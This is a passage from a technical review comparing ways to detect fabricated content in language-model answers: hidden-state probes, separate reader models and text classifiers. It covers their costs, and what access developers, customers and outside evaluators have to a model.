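Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, make the direct comparison. They tried to find the first token of each unsupported passage in Mistral-7B's answers, using either Mistral's hidden states or those of SmolLM2, a reader with 1.7 billion parameters. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives 0.005:

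| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2 as reader |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on each token | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label-sequence layer | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label-sequence layer | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The label-sequence layer learns which labels tend to follow one another, for example that a passage can't continue before it has started. The much smaller reader does better with three of the five classifiers and has the highest score overall.

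These results look more like a tie than a win for the reader, because the test data contain only 57 such tokens and each classifier ran with a single random seed. The choice of layers also matters about as much as the choice of model. When Gupta and Buscaldi detected errors in SmolLM2's own answers on another dataset, replacing their selected layers with random ones raised the simplest classifier's score from 0.330 to 0.380, a larger change than four of the five gaps in the table. Still, nothing in these results suggests that someone checking answers against a document needs the writer's hidden states.

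### What each level of access adds

The levels below run from least to most access, and each one adds to what the levels above it allow:

| Access to the writer | What it allows | Evidence on detection | Added cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Reader model or text classifier | LoRA readers within 0.02 to 0.04 of same-model AUC on long answers | A second model has to process the answer |
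| Repeated samples | Semantic entropy | No better than token entropy on LongFact | Ten continuations per name or date |
| Top few probabilities | Approximate entropy, trained output detector | Close to a probe on some short answers, untested on long ones | Very little |
| Full logits | Equivalent of a linear probe on the final hidden state | Going from 10 to 1,000 probabilities added 0.01 on short answers | Tens of thousands of numbers per token |
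| Hidden states | Linear probe on any layer | 0.11 to 0.22 above entropy on long answers | One dot product per token |
| Weights | LoRA probe | About 0.04 above a linear probe on long answers | Training, and either altered writing or a second pass |

The gains in different rows can't be added together because they have different baselines. Nobody seems to have compared a detector that uses a good reader with the same detector plus the writer's hidden states, on either short or long answers. A reader needs only text, so it belongs in the output-side baseline as Li, Ma and Wang define it. Adding one to that baseline might well remove much of the gain they found on multiple choice.

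A reader can add little computation. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so an 8B reader adds about 11% to the computation needed to process an answer's tokens with a 70B writer, and 2% with a 405B one. The reader can also process a finished answer in one pass, whereas the writer produces it token by token. In *Grounding Probes*, this pass took 60 milliseconds per response with the 3B reader and 198 with the 14B one.

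Stopping an answer midway is harder when a second model reads the text, because the system has to feed it each new token as it appears and keep the two models synchronized. A linear probe on the writing model uses the same forward pass that produces the next token, so it can score a false date almost as soon as the date appears. This speed advantage is probably more dependable than the small advantage in AUC.

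A LoRA probe can also run in the same pass, if training keeps its effect on the writing small. Alternatively, the original model can write the text and a modified copy can then process it. This leaves the writing unchanged, but the copy is as large as the original, so using a smaller model to read the text may be a better use of compute. Mrykhin and Malykh's method involves a similar choice, because inserting vectors at the start of the text changes every later hidden state.

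A linear probe is fitted to one model's hidden states, so it has to be retrained when that model changes. A reader can stay the same, but it can be sensitive to how it is run. During development of *Grounding Probes*, AUCs fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the reader accidentally ran at a different numerical precision from the one used in training.

### Developers, customers and outside evaluators

A developer already has the hidden states, so a linear probe adds almost no computation to running the model. Labels are the main expense, though a modest one. Han and colleagues paid about $6.60 per 1,000 claims for automated checking, two-thirds of it for web searches. At that price, labelling 8,000 answers with 50 claims each would cost about $2,600. A separate model reading the answers would probably detect nearly as many fabrications, so the developer mostly gains speed and a simpler system by using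 its own model's states.

The developer could also share a probe's output without sharing the hidden states. The output is one number per token, which an interface could return alongside the text, as some do with log-probabilities.

Customers of OpenAI's strongest models and Google's Gemini 3.X models can't get even log-probabilities, so they have only text and repeated samples. OpenAI's cheaper models can return log-probabilities with reasoning off, but turning it off also changes how the model answers.

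For answers based on a document, text is probably enough. A customer can combine an open reader with a text classifier, a combination that reached 0.924 in *Grounding Probes*. For facts from memory, the results on GPT-4o-mini suggest that an open reader will miss many errors and raise many false alarms. At Han and colleagues' price, searching for evidence on every claim in a 50-claim answer costs about 33 cents. Someone who checks a few important answers a day should probably search for every claim. A reader makes more sense for someone who has thousands of answers and needs to decide which claims to search for first.

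Outside evaluators typically get more access than customers, but the published terms mostly describe access to more text. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) reports that OpenAI let it use the final model and a "railfree" version through an interface. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR doesn't list logits, hidden states or weights among the things it received. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had earlier given METR access to their most capable internal models, again with raw chains of thought, for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

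METR was not looking for invented citations in either case, so we can infer little from these terms about what an evaluator of fabrication could negotiate. But the evaluator would need only the text to run a reader on the answers. The raw reasoning might also help if the model expresses doubts there that it leaves out of its answer, although none of the studies here tests this.

An evaluator would have a stronger case for access to hidden states if it wanted to measure what they add to a good reader, or to learn whether they reveal confident errors that a reader misses. Checking a developer's claims about its own probe requires much less access. The evaluator could send the developer a set of prompts, receive the model's answers with a probe score for every token, and label the answers independently.
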